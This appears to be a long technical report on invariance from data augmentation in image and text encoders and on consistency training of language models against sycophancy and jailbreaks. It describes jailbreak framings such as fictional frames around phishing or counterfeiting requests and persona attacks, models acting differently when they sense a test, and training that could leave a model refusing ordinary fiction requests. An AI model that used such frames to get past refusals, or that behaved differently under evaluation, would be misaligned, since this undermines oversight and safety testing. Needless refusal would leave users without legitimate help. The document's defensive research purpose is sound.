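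Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, added random rotation to a model's training and tested how much information about rotation the model lost. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet categories, then fitted a linear classifier to predict which of four orientations an image was in. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time without random rotation in the training and 43.3% with it, where guessing would give 25%. Object classification accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both copies of a photograph by the same random angle raised the rotation score only to 45.5%, and object accuracy fell further, to 78.1%. The researchers point out that someone without labels can't know in advance whether to include rotation.

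Stronger augmentation removes more information from an encoder's representations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, trained encoders with increasingly strong colour shifts. As the shifts grew stronger, the representations held less information about each image's colours, and the encoders became less accurate at recognising flowers and food.

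### How an average hides a loss

Losses can also be uneven within a single task. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) studied networks trained with labels. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and used it to identify species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the pre-training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. They also found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, affects classes unequally, so augmentation is not the only cause of such losses.

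In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) traced how this happens. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and varied the minimum crop size, which by default is 8% of the photograph.

| Smallest crop | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the photograph | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
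| 8% of the photograph | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |

The average hides the damage because most classes gained a little. The 50 harmed classes lost 5.18 percentage points on average, which lowered the overall average by only 0.26 points. The other 950 classes gained 2.52 points on average, which raised it by 2.39. A single class counts for a thousandth of the overall average, so if its accuracy fell by 40 points, as happened with the harmed species in iNaturalist, the overall average would fall by 0.04 points. Anyone tuning the augmentation by average accuracy would probably take that for noise.

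The harm comes from overlap between classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the classifier learns to label photographs of wheels "car". Accuracy then falls on "wheel", although the harmful crops came from "car". This explains why an earlier remedy failed, in which Balestriero and colleagues switched off the augmentation for the harmed classes only. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes fell further, to 43.0%. When they instead weakened cropping for the 50 classes whose labels the classifier had begun to assign wrongly more often, such as "car", accuracy on the harmed classes rose to 56.3%, while the overall average fell by only about 0.1 points.

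Some of the apparent damage came from the labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and changing the crops mainly affected which of the two the classifier predicted. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their measurements with newer annotations that accept any correct label for a picture. The 50 classes that had lost about 5 points of accuracy now lost about 1, and no class lost more than 11. Accuracy on "barn spider" had dropped from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but the strongest cropping gave the best result by the new ones.

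Some of the remaining errors were real mistakes. About 53% of the confusions that strong cropping made worse were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between classes that are practically the same, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. The researchers recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the errors class by class, which requires labels, at least for testing.

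*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent (2023)* extends the question from cropping to augmentations that combine two training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation (2024)* measures the gap between the best and worst classes with and without augmentation. It also describes a training method, tested on five datasets, that reduces how much augmentation widens the gap.

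Despite these losses, training for invariance can improve overall accuracy. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, penalized networks for giving different predictions to different augmented copies of one image, much like the consistency loss of Xie and colleagues. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.3% to 80.1% for one network and from 81.3% to 81.9% for another. These are averages over all classes, so accuracy may still have fallen in some of them.

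### A text encoder that used dropout instead of edits

Changing a few words can alter a sentence's meaning far more than a small colour shift alters a photograph. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) left the text unedited. It trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, to represent sentences, using a million sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence went through the model twice with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, here 10%. The two passes gave slightly different representations of the same sentence, which served as the positive pair. Other sentences served as negatives.

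The researchers compared this with ordinary text augmentations, keeping dropout on unless noted. The score is 100 times the correlation between the encoder's similarity values and human similarity ratings for sentence pairs.

| How the two copies differ | Score |
|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| Cropping away 10% of the sentence | 77.8 |
| Replacing one word with a synonym | 77.4 |
| Deleting one word | 75.9 |
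| Deleting 30% of the words | 68.2 |
| Letting BERT replace 15% of the words | 62.2 |
| No difference, with dropout off | 71.1 |
| No difference, with the same dropout in both passes | 43.6 |

Every edit did worse than dropout alone, and the two heaviest edits in the table did worse than using neither dropout nor an edit. One possible explanation is that edits change meaning. Deleting one word from "the test was not positive" can reverse it, and a model that fills in missing words may turn Monday into Tuesday. Training then teaches the encoder to ignore the difference. But changes in meaning may not fully explain the results. When Gao and colleagues tracked training with one word deleted, the encoder still brought sentences with similar meanings closer together. It fell short mainly in spreading different sentences apart, the property that Wang and Isola call uniformity.

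The last two rows show that the copies have to differ somehow. If they are identical, their encodings match automatically, and training only pushes different sentences apart, including those with similar meanings.

Paraphrases made by machine translation also did worse than dropout, scoring 78.7 with five million pairs. Xie and colleagues had successfully used the same kind of paraphrase to classify film reviews. Small changes in meaning probably don't affect whether a review is favourable, but they matter when comparing two sentences, so an augmentation can be valid for one task and harmful for another.

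Gao and colleagues got the best results by using sentence pairs written by humans. For each sentence in the collection, annotators had written one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. Using the sentences that follow as positives gave a score of 84.9, and adding the contradictions as negatives raised it to 86.2. The contradictions work like sensitivity pairs used in training.

### Remedies and their costs

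Leaving out an augmentation keeps the information it would remove but gives up the benefits of invariance. Several groups tried to keep both. The table shows one gain and one loss for each method, compared with a standard encoder. The figures are percentages, with R² for facial landmarks. They come from different set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Example of a gain | Example of a loss | What it requires |
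|---|---|---|---|
| Several encoders (Ericsson and Gouk) | Facial landmarks, 47 to 65 | Flowers, 83 to 81 | Three networks |
| Separate subspaces (Xiao and colleagues) | Wildlife species, 36.2 to 44.0 | Everyday objects, 81.0 to 79.2 | An extra copy of each image for every augmentation it preserves |
| Invariance by layer (Zhang and Ma) | Wildlife species, 32.1 to 38.1 | One measure of object detection, 72.3 to 72.0 | Eight copies of each image and a ranking of augmentations |
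| Predicting the augmentation (Lee and colleagues) | Food, 61.5 to 65.6 | Car models, 48.2 to 47.5 | Augmentations that numbers can describe |
| Invariance chosen at use (Chavhan and colleagues) | Facial landmarks, 61.0 to 82.0 | Small object images, 84.6 to 81.3 | Labelled examples of each new task |

The simplest remedy is to join the outputs of several encoders. When Ericsson and Gouk did this with their three encoders, the average score over six tasks rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Three copies of the standard encoder reached 0.69, so about half of the gain came from having more networks.

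Xiao and colleagues used a single encoder with several small networks on top, each producing its own representation. If the augmentations are rotation and colour shift, training makes four copies of each photograph: a reference, one that differs from it in both rotation and colour, one that differs only in colour, and one that differs only in rotation. The first small network has to match the reference to the copy that differs in both, so it learns to ignore both. The second has to match the reference to the copy with the same rotation and reject the other two, so it must record rotation. The third does the same for colour. The encoder therefore has to keep all the information these networks use. The classifier's accuracy at judging which way up a picture was had dropped to 43.3%. With this method, it reached 65.2%.

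Part of the gain in the table came from using more augmentations. When Xiao and colleagues gave standard MoCo the same three augmentations and the same number of small networks, it identified 43.4% of wildlife species, against 45.9% for their best version. Preserving information also had a drawback, because a model can misuse any cue it still records. When the final classifier could use the representation that recorded texture, it relied on texture too much, and its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 48.0% to 44.1%.

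In *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, Zhang and Ma (2022) divided the encoder into four stages and applied a contrastive loss after each. The first stage was trained to ignore only crops and colour shifts, and each later stage to ignore one more augmentation, so the less useful augmentations affected only the deepest layers. On 100 ImageNet categories, adding rotation to the last stage alone lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.2%, while adding it from the first stage onward lowered accuracy to 60.9%. Accuracy also depended on the order of the other augmentations, and was 64.5% with the worst order they tried.

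During training, Zhang and Ma also gave the augmentation's settings, such as the change in brightness, to the small network on top of the encoder. That network could then cancel the colour change, so training put less pressure on the encoder to discard colour. To test this, they tried to predict how much the colour shift differed between two copies, on a ten-level scale, from the copies' representations. Accuracy was 25.0% with an ordinary encoder and 65.3% with the new one. It was 12.1% from the output of the small network, where training makes the two copies agree, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Information can thus be almost absent from that output and still be present a few layers earlier.

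Lee and colleagues made the encoder keep the information by adding a second task. A small network receives the encoder's representations of both copies and has to predict how their crop positions and colour settings differ. The total loss is

L = L_agreement + λ L_prediction

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The first term applies to the output of the network on top of the encoder, and the second to the encoder itself, so the two don't directly conflict. The gain was largest for a small encoder trained on few images, whose accuracy on flowers rose from 59.2% to 72.2%. The method needs no additional copies and almost no extra computation. It does require a numerical description of each augmentation. Brightness has one, but a paraphrase written by a language model doesn't, and Lee and colleagues name image changes made by another neural network as a case where their method may not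 apply.

In *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder whose invariances can be chosen after training. The encoder takes a second input, a short list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how invariant it should be to each group of augmentations. During training, the list changes from batch to batch, and the augmentations change to match. A user with labelled examples of a task then keeps the encoder fixed and fits the list together with a simple classifier. This fitting produced strong invariance for tasks about naming objects and weaker invariance for tasks about locating body parts or facial features.

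With a ResNet-50, the flexible encoder raised the average over ten tasks from 67.8 to 72.7, while briefly fine-tuning the standard encoder on each task raised it to 71.5. With a larger Transformer, fine-tuning did slightly better than the flexible encoder (74.1 against 73.7). When given five examples of each plant disease to learn from, the flexible Transformer was less accurate than the standard one (84.6% against 91.4%).

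### Newer and larger encoders

These measurements come from image encoders, mostly ResNets, trained on at most 1.28 million photographs, and from a text encoder built on BERT. Developers have since trained much larger encoders, some with few hand-made augmentations. An encoder that isn't trained to match differently coloured copies of an image is less likely to discard colour, so the losses reported here may not apply to it.

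However, using fewer augmentations does not guarantee that the information stays usable. The distortion that Zaliaduonis and colleagues found in synthetic tests in 2026 may also affect large encoders.

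## Deciding which rewrites a model should ignore

Rewriting a prompt can lose information, just as augmenting a photograph or a sentence can. Irpan and colleagues want to make a model invariant to "certain irrelevant cues" in the prompt, so the developer has to work out which cues are irrelevant.

### The same-answer test

A developer can check any rewrite by asking whether the best answer to the wrapped prompt would be the same as the best answer to the plain one, such as "Can I put honey in porridge?"

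| Wrapped prompt | Best answer, compared with the plain prompt | How to use the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "can i put honey in poridge" | The same | Match the whole answer |
| "I'm nine years old. Can I put honey in porridge?" | The same decision in simpler words | Match only the decision |
| "Can I put honey in my baby's porridge?" | A different decision | Keep it as a sensitivity pair |

Honey can give babies under one botulism, a dangerous illness, so the correct answer is no for the parent but yes for the other two users. The nine-year-old also needs simpler words. If training matched the whole text of the answer, the model would learn to address children as it addresses adults.

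Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made the same distinction for images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They assume an oracle o, such as a human judge, that gives every image its correct label. A change Δx to an image x is a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and semantic if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). For a chatbot, the best answer takes the place of the label. People disagree more about best answers than about image labels, so the developer's guidelines usually have to serve as the oracle.

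A pair of prompts passes the test if the best answer to both is the same, even if the model currently answers them differently. In one pair from Han and colleagues, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, and the second version adds a guideline that children under 24 months shouldn't eat them uncut. A model may warn the parent only when it sees the guideline, but the danger exists either way, so the best answer always includes the warning and the pair passes. The pair would fail if the second version instead added a note that the child is allergic to tomatoes. A model trained to answer as if it had seen that note would warn parents about an allergy their children don't have.

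### Relations other than equality

Most consistency training demands equal answers, but equality is only one way for two answers to be consistent. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues define consistency with two relations, R between prompts and S between answers:

φ = 1[ R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂) ] − 1

Here y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to the prompts x₁ and x₂. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The score φ is therefore −1 when the prompts are related by R but the answers are not related by S, and 0 otherwise. Invariance is the case where S means "the same answer".

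Another case is equivariance, where a change g to the prompt should produce a matching change g′ in the answer:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

For example, if a rewrite swaps options B and D in a multiple-choice question, a model that chose B should now choose D. Training it to give the same letter both times would teach it to choose by letter rather than by content.

A third case combines the first two: the answer stays the same within a class of prompts and changes in a set way between classes. Pres and colleagues apply this to users with different values. Suppose a Christian and a Muslim each ask for a prayer to say before dinner. Each answer should satisfy that user's principles and not the other's. If both ask how long to boil rice, they can get the same answer. Pres and colleagues add that users should state such preferences or consent to their use, and that nobody should infer them from protected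 attributes such as race.

The formula gives any pair of prompts outside R a score of 0, whatever the answers are. This gap matters for safety training because a developer who lists only the pairs that need equal answers will never penalise a model for treating the baby's porridge like everyone else's. Pairs that need different answers require a separate relation.

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that their framework only moves the difficulty from writing correct answers to choosing relations. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do the judging. Their reply is convincing for S but less so for R. It is easy to see that "yes" and "no" disagree, but a judge has to know about infant botulism to see that the two porridge questions *should* get different answers, and that is most of the knowledge needed to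 answer them. Pres and colleagues also leave open when consistency makes a model more robust and when it causes "harmful rigidity".

### What each kind of rewrite can tell a model

Every kind of rewrite is relevant in some conversations. For each of eight common kinds, the table gives a case for ignoring it and a case for using it.

| Kind of rewrite | Ignore it when | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
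| Stated opinion | The user is guessing | The user has checked a source |
| Claimed expertise | The user asks for the capital of Peru | An electrician asks how to test a circuit |
| Fictional frame | The story is a pretext for dangerous instructions | The user wants a story |
| Persona | The role is a way round a refusal | The user wants a tutor who gives only hints |
| Format | The prompt has typos or odd spacing | The user wants a one-line answer |
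| Language | The user asks for a sum | The answer depends on the user's country |
| Tone | An angry user asks when the shop closes | The message suggests that the user is in danger |
| Signs of being tested | The prompt looks like an exam question | The files are copies that the model may delete |

A stated opinion may correct a model's mistake. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) collected 1,000 cases in which models first answered wrongly and a simulated user then suggested the correct answer while expressing uncertainty. Models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning on their reasoning, accepted between 64.8% and 79.6%. The user was right every time, so a model that agreed with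 everything would have scored 100%. The result shows only that a model can become too resistant to correction, and it needs to be considered alongside a test with wrong suggestions.

A user's claimed expertise makes their opinion more likely to be right and changes how much detail is useful. But anyone can type "I'm a doctor", so a developer may decide that the model should never give out dangerous information because of such a claim. Other facts about a user often shouldn't affect the answer. Pres and colleagues describe pairs of prompts that ask the same question and differ only in cues to the user's background, such as gender or class. They want the answers to match when the background is irrelevant to the task, while leaving the model free to use context that is relevant.

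Fictional frames and personas change the task itself. A user who asks for the plot of *Hamlet* in a pirate's voice wants the pirate's voice as well as the plot, so training should make the model's decision whether to answer match its decision on the plain request, without removing the voice. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applies consistency training to attacks that use examples in the prompt to draw the model into a persona, and to conversations designed to create frustration over several turns. In attacks like these, the persona serves a goal the developer has already ruled out, so training the model to ignore it is much easier to defend.

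Format changes are the safest rewrites for a model to ignore. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reviews studies in which a model's accuracy shifted with letter case, separators, spacing or the order of the options, none of which should affect which option is right. The problem may be smaller in ordinary use than in benchmarks. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) measured the effect of small prompt changes when models were limited to one-token answers, roughly a single word. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Before training a format problem away, it therefore makes sense to measure it with answers of the length that users see.

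Translating a prompt should change the language of the answer and usually nothing else. But language is also a weak hint about where the user lives. Someone who asks in Italian which number to dial for an ambulance probably wants the number for Italy. Even a perfect translation can therefore fail the same-answer test.

A user's tone more often affects how a model should say something than what it should say. A frightened user and a calm one who describe the same mole need the same medical advice, but the frightened one may also need reassurance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that reducing sycophancy shouldn't mean removing supportive behaviour, and that training should stop rewarding a model for pleasing users when this gets in the way of correcting them. Training a model to give word-for-word identical answers across tones would remove the support along with the flattery.

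Signs of being tested are a good target for invariance, because a developer learns little from a safety test if the model behaves differently outside it. But these signs can also carry real information about consequences, as when a user explains that a database is a practice copy. Pres and colleagues also suggest that strong consistency training in general may push a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is evaluating it. They treat this as a reason for further testing, not a decisive objection.

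### Three published pairs

Researchers have published examples of the pairs they train on, and some are hard to classify.

In one pair of prompts from Africa and Mani, the plain prompt comes from a user who has a small emergency fund and asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. The wrapped prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for potentially higher returns. Training pushes the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it would answer the plain one.

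The case for this pair is that a user who may need their emergency fund next week shouldn't put it into shares, however adventurous they feel, so the best decision is probably the same for both. Africa and Mani were also studying a model they had deliberately trained to give risky advice, and weren't trying to build a financial adviser.

The case against it is that advice on most other investments depends on the user's stated willingness to take risks. The user has also volunteered this preference, and Pres and colleagues would let a model use it. Africa and Mani's dataset has 6,000 financial questions in both forms, and the added sentence can't be irrelevant to all of them. For example, it changes the best answer about a pension that the user won't touch for 30 years. The pair about the emergency fund passes the test if training matches only the decision, but the rule that generated the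 pair fails it.

The alignment evaluation could easily miss the damage because it consisted of 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model that had stopped taking investors' preferences into account could still do well on them.

Another of their pairs uses arithmetic. The plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, using the Euclidean algorithm. In the wrapped prompt, the user divides 56 by 21, gets a remainder of 14, concludes that the answer is 14 and asks whether this is right. The algorithm divides repeatedly until nothing is left over:

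56 = 2 × 21 + 14
21 = 1 × 14 + 7
14 = 2 × 7 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 7, so the answer is 7. The user's division was correct, but they stopped one step too early.

One reason to use the pair is that the correct number is 7 in both cases, and a model that works through the algorithm won't endorse 14. But the wrapped prompt is a different question, and the best reply to it starts with "no", confirms the first division and shows the missing step. The target can't do this because it comes from a prompt that doesn't include the user's attempt. Training should therefore match the 7 without constraining the explanation.

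The scores would not show the loss here either. Africa and Mani's test questions came with no suggested answer, a correct one or a wrong one. When the suggestion was wrong, a judge model decided whether the reply agreed with the user or gave the correct answer. A model that ignored the user's work and just computed the divisor would do well on all three kinds of question.

The last pair comes from Han and colleagues. The plain prompt asks for a phishing script, a text that tricks people into giving away personal information. The wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer does this to a victim. Han and colleagues present a refusal as the right response to both, and contrast it with the output of a BCT-trained model, which began to write the scene.

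There is a good argument for refusing. Dialogue written to deceive a character on screen could also deceive a real person on the phone, and the user can delete the stage directions. Even the plain prompt asks for a "script". The fictional frame also came from a collection of jailbreaks, so in this dataset it was a pretext.

On the other hand, films about fraud are common, and most people who ask for help with one are presumably writing one. A scene can show how a scammer creates panic without supplying a reusable text. That would probably be the best answer here, and it differs from both full compliance and the refusal used as the target. The opening of the scene that Han and colleagues print is harmless, since it contains only a title, a dimly lit apartment and a woman on the phone.

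Another of their pairs is easier to judge. It places a request for a counterfeiting tutorial inside a novel, but still asks for the character's methods and steps. Both examples use the same kind of frame, so the frame alone can't decide the matter. The test is whether the answer would still contain the dangerous content without the story. A developer may still choose to refuse borderline scenes because attackers will look for them, but should then record this as a drawback and measure it with requests from honest screenwriters.

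### When a model ignores a change that matters

Research on image classifiers shows that training for invariance to the wrong changes can make a model miss differences that people see. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. In the familiar kind, a change too small for people to notice alters the classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the reverse, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples, where people see a different object but the classifier's output stays the same.

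To make such images, they built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into 1,000 category scores and a much longer list of leftover numbers that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the leftover numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The classifier was fairly accurate on ordinary images, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 24.7% for a ResNet-50. A different version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

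Those networks had no special training for robustness. Such training can make the problem worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* with the extreme case of collapse, where a classifier gives every image the same label. That classifier is perfectly robust, since no small change can alter its output. They concluded that researchers have to measure accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

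Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) gave a general reason for the trade-off in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Developers usually train a classifier to give the same answer when its input changes by any amount up to some size ε. This works only if every harmless change is smaller than every change that matters, which isn't true under simple measures of size.

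The porridge question shows the problem in text. Suppose a developer measures a rewrite by the number of words it adds, and trains the model to ignore rewrites that add at most ε words. Adding "my baby's" adds two words and changes the right answer. Adding a story about the user's weekend adds 60 words and doesn't change it. If ε is 1, the model gets no training to ignore the story. If ε is 60, it learns to ignore both the story and "my baby's". Any value from 2 to 59 has both faults, because the model learns to ignore "my baby's" and the story may still affect its answer.

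A better measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect one is as hard as the task itself. Under a perfect measure, inputs with the same label would always be closer together than inputs with different labels, so anyone who had it could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

They tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits for which researchers had made models robust to fairly large changes. An automated method altered 100 digits in each of three ways. Each change was limited in size and designed to make the digit look like a different one. Human volunteers then labelled the results. The last two columns show the share of images that each model labelled as people did, counting only images in which people now saw a different digit.

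| Permitted change | People agreed on a new digit | Ordinary model agreed with people | Five robust models agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The robust models did worse than the ordinary one in every row, although some were tested on larger changes than their designers had planned for. All six models labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

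Another model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered by the automated method, it kept the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched people's labels for 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same even when the alteration changed which digit the image showed.

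Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are neat and centred, and few lie close to a different digit. A model can ignore large changes and still score well on such a test set. A sycophancy benchmark in which every user is wrong has the same weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues partly fixed the problem by also training on small rotations and shifts, which don't change which digit an image shows. The models then agreed with people more often, though those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary model. For prompts, this suggests that adding plenty of safe rewrites, such as typos and paraphrases, may help but won't make up for bad ones. Digits are much simpler than conversations, so the percentages don't carry over, but the argument about size applies to any rule that accepts rewrites by their length or form without regard to meaning.

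### Choosing rewrites without labels

A developer with thousands of pairs can't read them all. Several cheaper checks exist, and each catches different mistakes.

A second model can compare the two prompts and judge whether a good answer to one would also be a good answer to the other. It should base this on the prompts rather than the answers, because agreement between answers doesn't show that the prompts call for the same answer. In Africa and Mani's three-format procedure, GPT-4o-mini checks only whether the answers agree. The second model also needs enough knowledge of the subject, and it may make the same mistakes as the model in training, especially if both come from the same developer. If rewrites build on earlier rewrites, the second model should compare the last version with the original, because small changes add up.

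Another check is to delete the cue from the wrapped prompt and see whether the plain prompt is left. Han and colleagues describe the plain prompt as a part of the wrapped one for both sycophancy and jailbreaks. This is true of their sycophancy questions, where deleting the user's remark restores the original, but not of the film scene, where deleting the film leaves a request for a conversation between two people. In the arithmetic pair, deleting the user's calculation leaves "Is this right?" with nothing to refer to. The film and arithmetic pairs therefore change more than the cue. The savings pair passes the check because deleting one sentence restores the plain prompt exactly. Deletion can reveal accidental changes, but it doesn't show whether the cue itself matters.

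Sensitivity pairs address that question directly, and every kind of rewrite needs some. Tramèr and colleagues mention a text-classification technique that would produce them, in which people make the fewest edits needed to change a document's meaning. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests what such a pair could look like for opinions. A model gives an answer and then receives either unsupported pressure or real evidence. A good model resists the pressure and revises its answer in response to the evidence.

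Many models seem to need this check. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.90, so models that deferred less to users also tended to learn less from good sources. Adding sensitivity pairs to training may not fully separate the two behaviours. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found that improving one often harmed the other, even when training targeted both, and that the two depend on overlapping parts of the network.

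The rewrites should also vary, both in wording and in whether the user's suggestion is right. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to group prompts internally more by wording than by meaning. A model trained to ignore one phrasing of an opinion may therefore fail to ignore another. Han and colleagues vary the phrasing widely, from hedged guesses to appeals to authority, but the user suggests a wrong option in all 14,222 of their training pairs. The frozen copy that supplies the target usually picks the right option, so a model could lower its loss by learning to avoid whatever the user names. Chua and colleagues remove this shortcut by choosing the suggested option at random, so that it is right as often as chance would predict.

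The strength of a rewrite is harder to set. A rewrite too weak to affect the model teaches it nothing, but a stronger one can affect it through either pressure or evidence. "THE ANSWER IS C" is more insistent than "I think it's C" but contains no more evidence. "The textbook says C" contains evidence that a sensible reader would give weight. Developers can therefore strengthen a cue with repetition, confidence or capital letters, but should avoid adding reasons to believe it. Keeping only the pairs on which the model's behaviour changes doesn't separate pressure from evidence, since both can change it.

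### A good average and a bad class

A filter can remove most bad rewrites and still leave one class full of them. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 rewrites, and 800 of them change the right answer. A filter that catches 80% of those 800 and wrongly discards 5% of the good ones keeps 160 bad rewrites and 8,740 good ones, so 1.8% of what remains is bad.

Now suppose 500 of the rewrites are fictional frames. These are hard to judge, so 300 of them are bad and the checker catches only half of those.

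| | All rewrites | Fictional frames | Other rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Bad | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| Bad and caught | 640 | 150 | 490 |
| Good but discarded | 460 | 10 | 450 |
| Kept | 8,900 | 340 | 8,560 |
| Bad among those kept | 160 (1.8%) | 150 (44%) | 10 (0.1%) |

Almost all the remaining errors are in the fictional frames, where 44% of the kept pairs teach the model to ignore something that matters. If the targets are refusals, the model may learn to refuse ordinary requests for fiction.

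A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen kept rewrites would expect to find about two bad ones. About four of the 100 would be fictional, so the reviewer could easily miss the high share of bad rewrites among fictional frames. Reading 100 fictional frames would turn up about 44 bad ones. The developer could drop all fictional frames, which would cut the overall share of bad rewrites to 0.1% but leave the model with no training against fictional jailbreaks. A narrower fix is to keep the frames in which the story would still contain the dangerous instructions, and to use requests for ordinary stories as sensitivity pairs.

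## Where the training targets come from, and when they entrench bad behaviour

After choosing the rewrites, the developer needs targets for the model to match. These targets come from the model's own behaviour, so they can carry over its faults as well as its strengths.

### From a plain answer to a target

To make a training example for BCT, the developer asks the model a plain question, such as whether bats are blind, and stores the answer. They then add text to the question, such as "I'm pretty sure they are", and fine-tune the model to give the stored answer to the altered question. Irpan and colleagues generated all their targets from the model before fine-tuning began, then trained on each pair once.

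These steps don't check whether the stored answer is right, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" to the plain question will learn to say "yes" whatever the user thinks. That answer is still wrong, but it isn't sycophantic, because it doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Irpan and colleagues accept this for sycophancy, and they contrast their method with an earlier one that left out questions the model got wrong.

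For jailbreaks, a bad target would be a harmful answer, so the team used the filter described earlier. It keeps only pairs where the model refuses the plain request, which removes bad targets, and complies with the wrapped one, which removes pairs the model would learn nothing from.

This step again requires human judgement, because someone has to define a refusal, and borderline cases are common. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to score their trained models, and checked it against their own labels on responses chosen to be difficult. The judge matched their labels on 91% of 80 decisions about whether an answer was unsafe, but on only 79% of 104 decisions about whether the model had refused a harmless request. A filter that relied on such a judge would make similar mistakes.

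Other kinds of safety training depend on filters too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before answering. The method uses training prompts labelled by safety category and filters the examples with a reward model, a network trained to score answers.

### When the model fails the plain prompt as well

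A filter can only keep good answers if the model gives some. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with reasoning models that often complied with plainly worded harmful requests. Before each harmful prompt, they added an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. A separate safety classifier then discarded unsafe answers, and they fine-tuned the model to give the remaining answers without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they used the model's ordinary answers, filtered by the same classifier.

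They also proved why a model's own filtered answers make a gentle target. Let p be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that pass the filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the answers that pass. Any other target distribution r that contains only passing answers satisfies

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first term on the right is the minimum divergence needed to remove the bad answers. The second is any additional divergence, which is zero only when r = p⁺.

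Suppose a model complies with a harmful request half the time, refuses with an explanation 40% of the time and refuses curtly 10% of the time. Filtering out the compliant answers leaves explained and curt refusals in a ratio of four to one, at a distance of 0.69 from the original distribution. If the targets instead come from another model that refuses curtly four times out of five, the distance is 1.52, because the model has to learn to refuse every time and to do so in a new style. The instruction *ThinkSafe* adds also moves the target away from the filtered distribution p⁺, so the proof establishes an advantage for *ThinkSafe* over training on another model's answers only when that shift is small enough.

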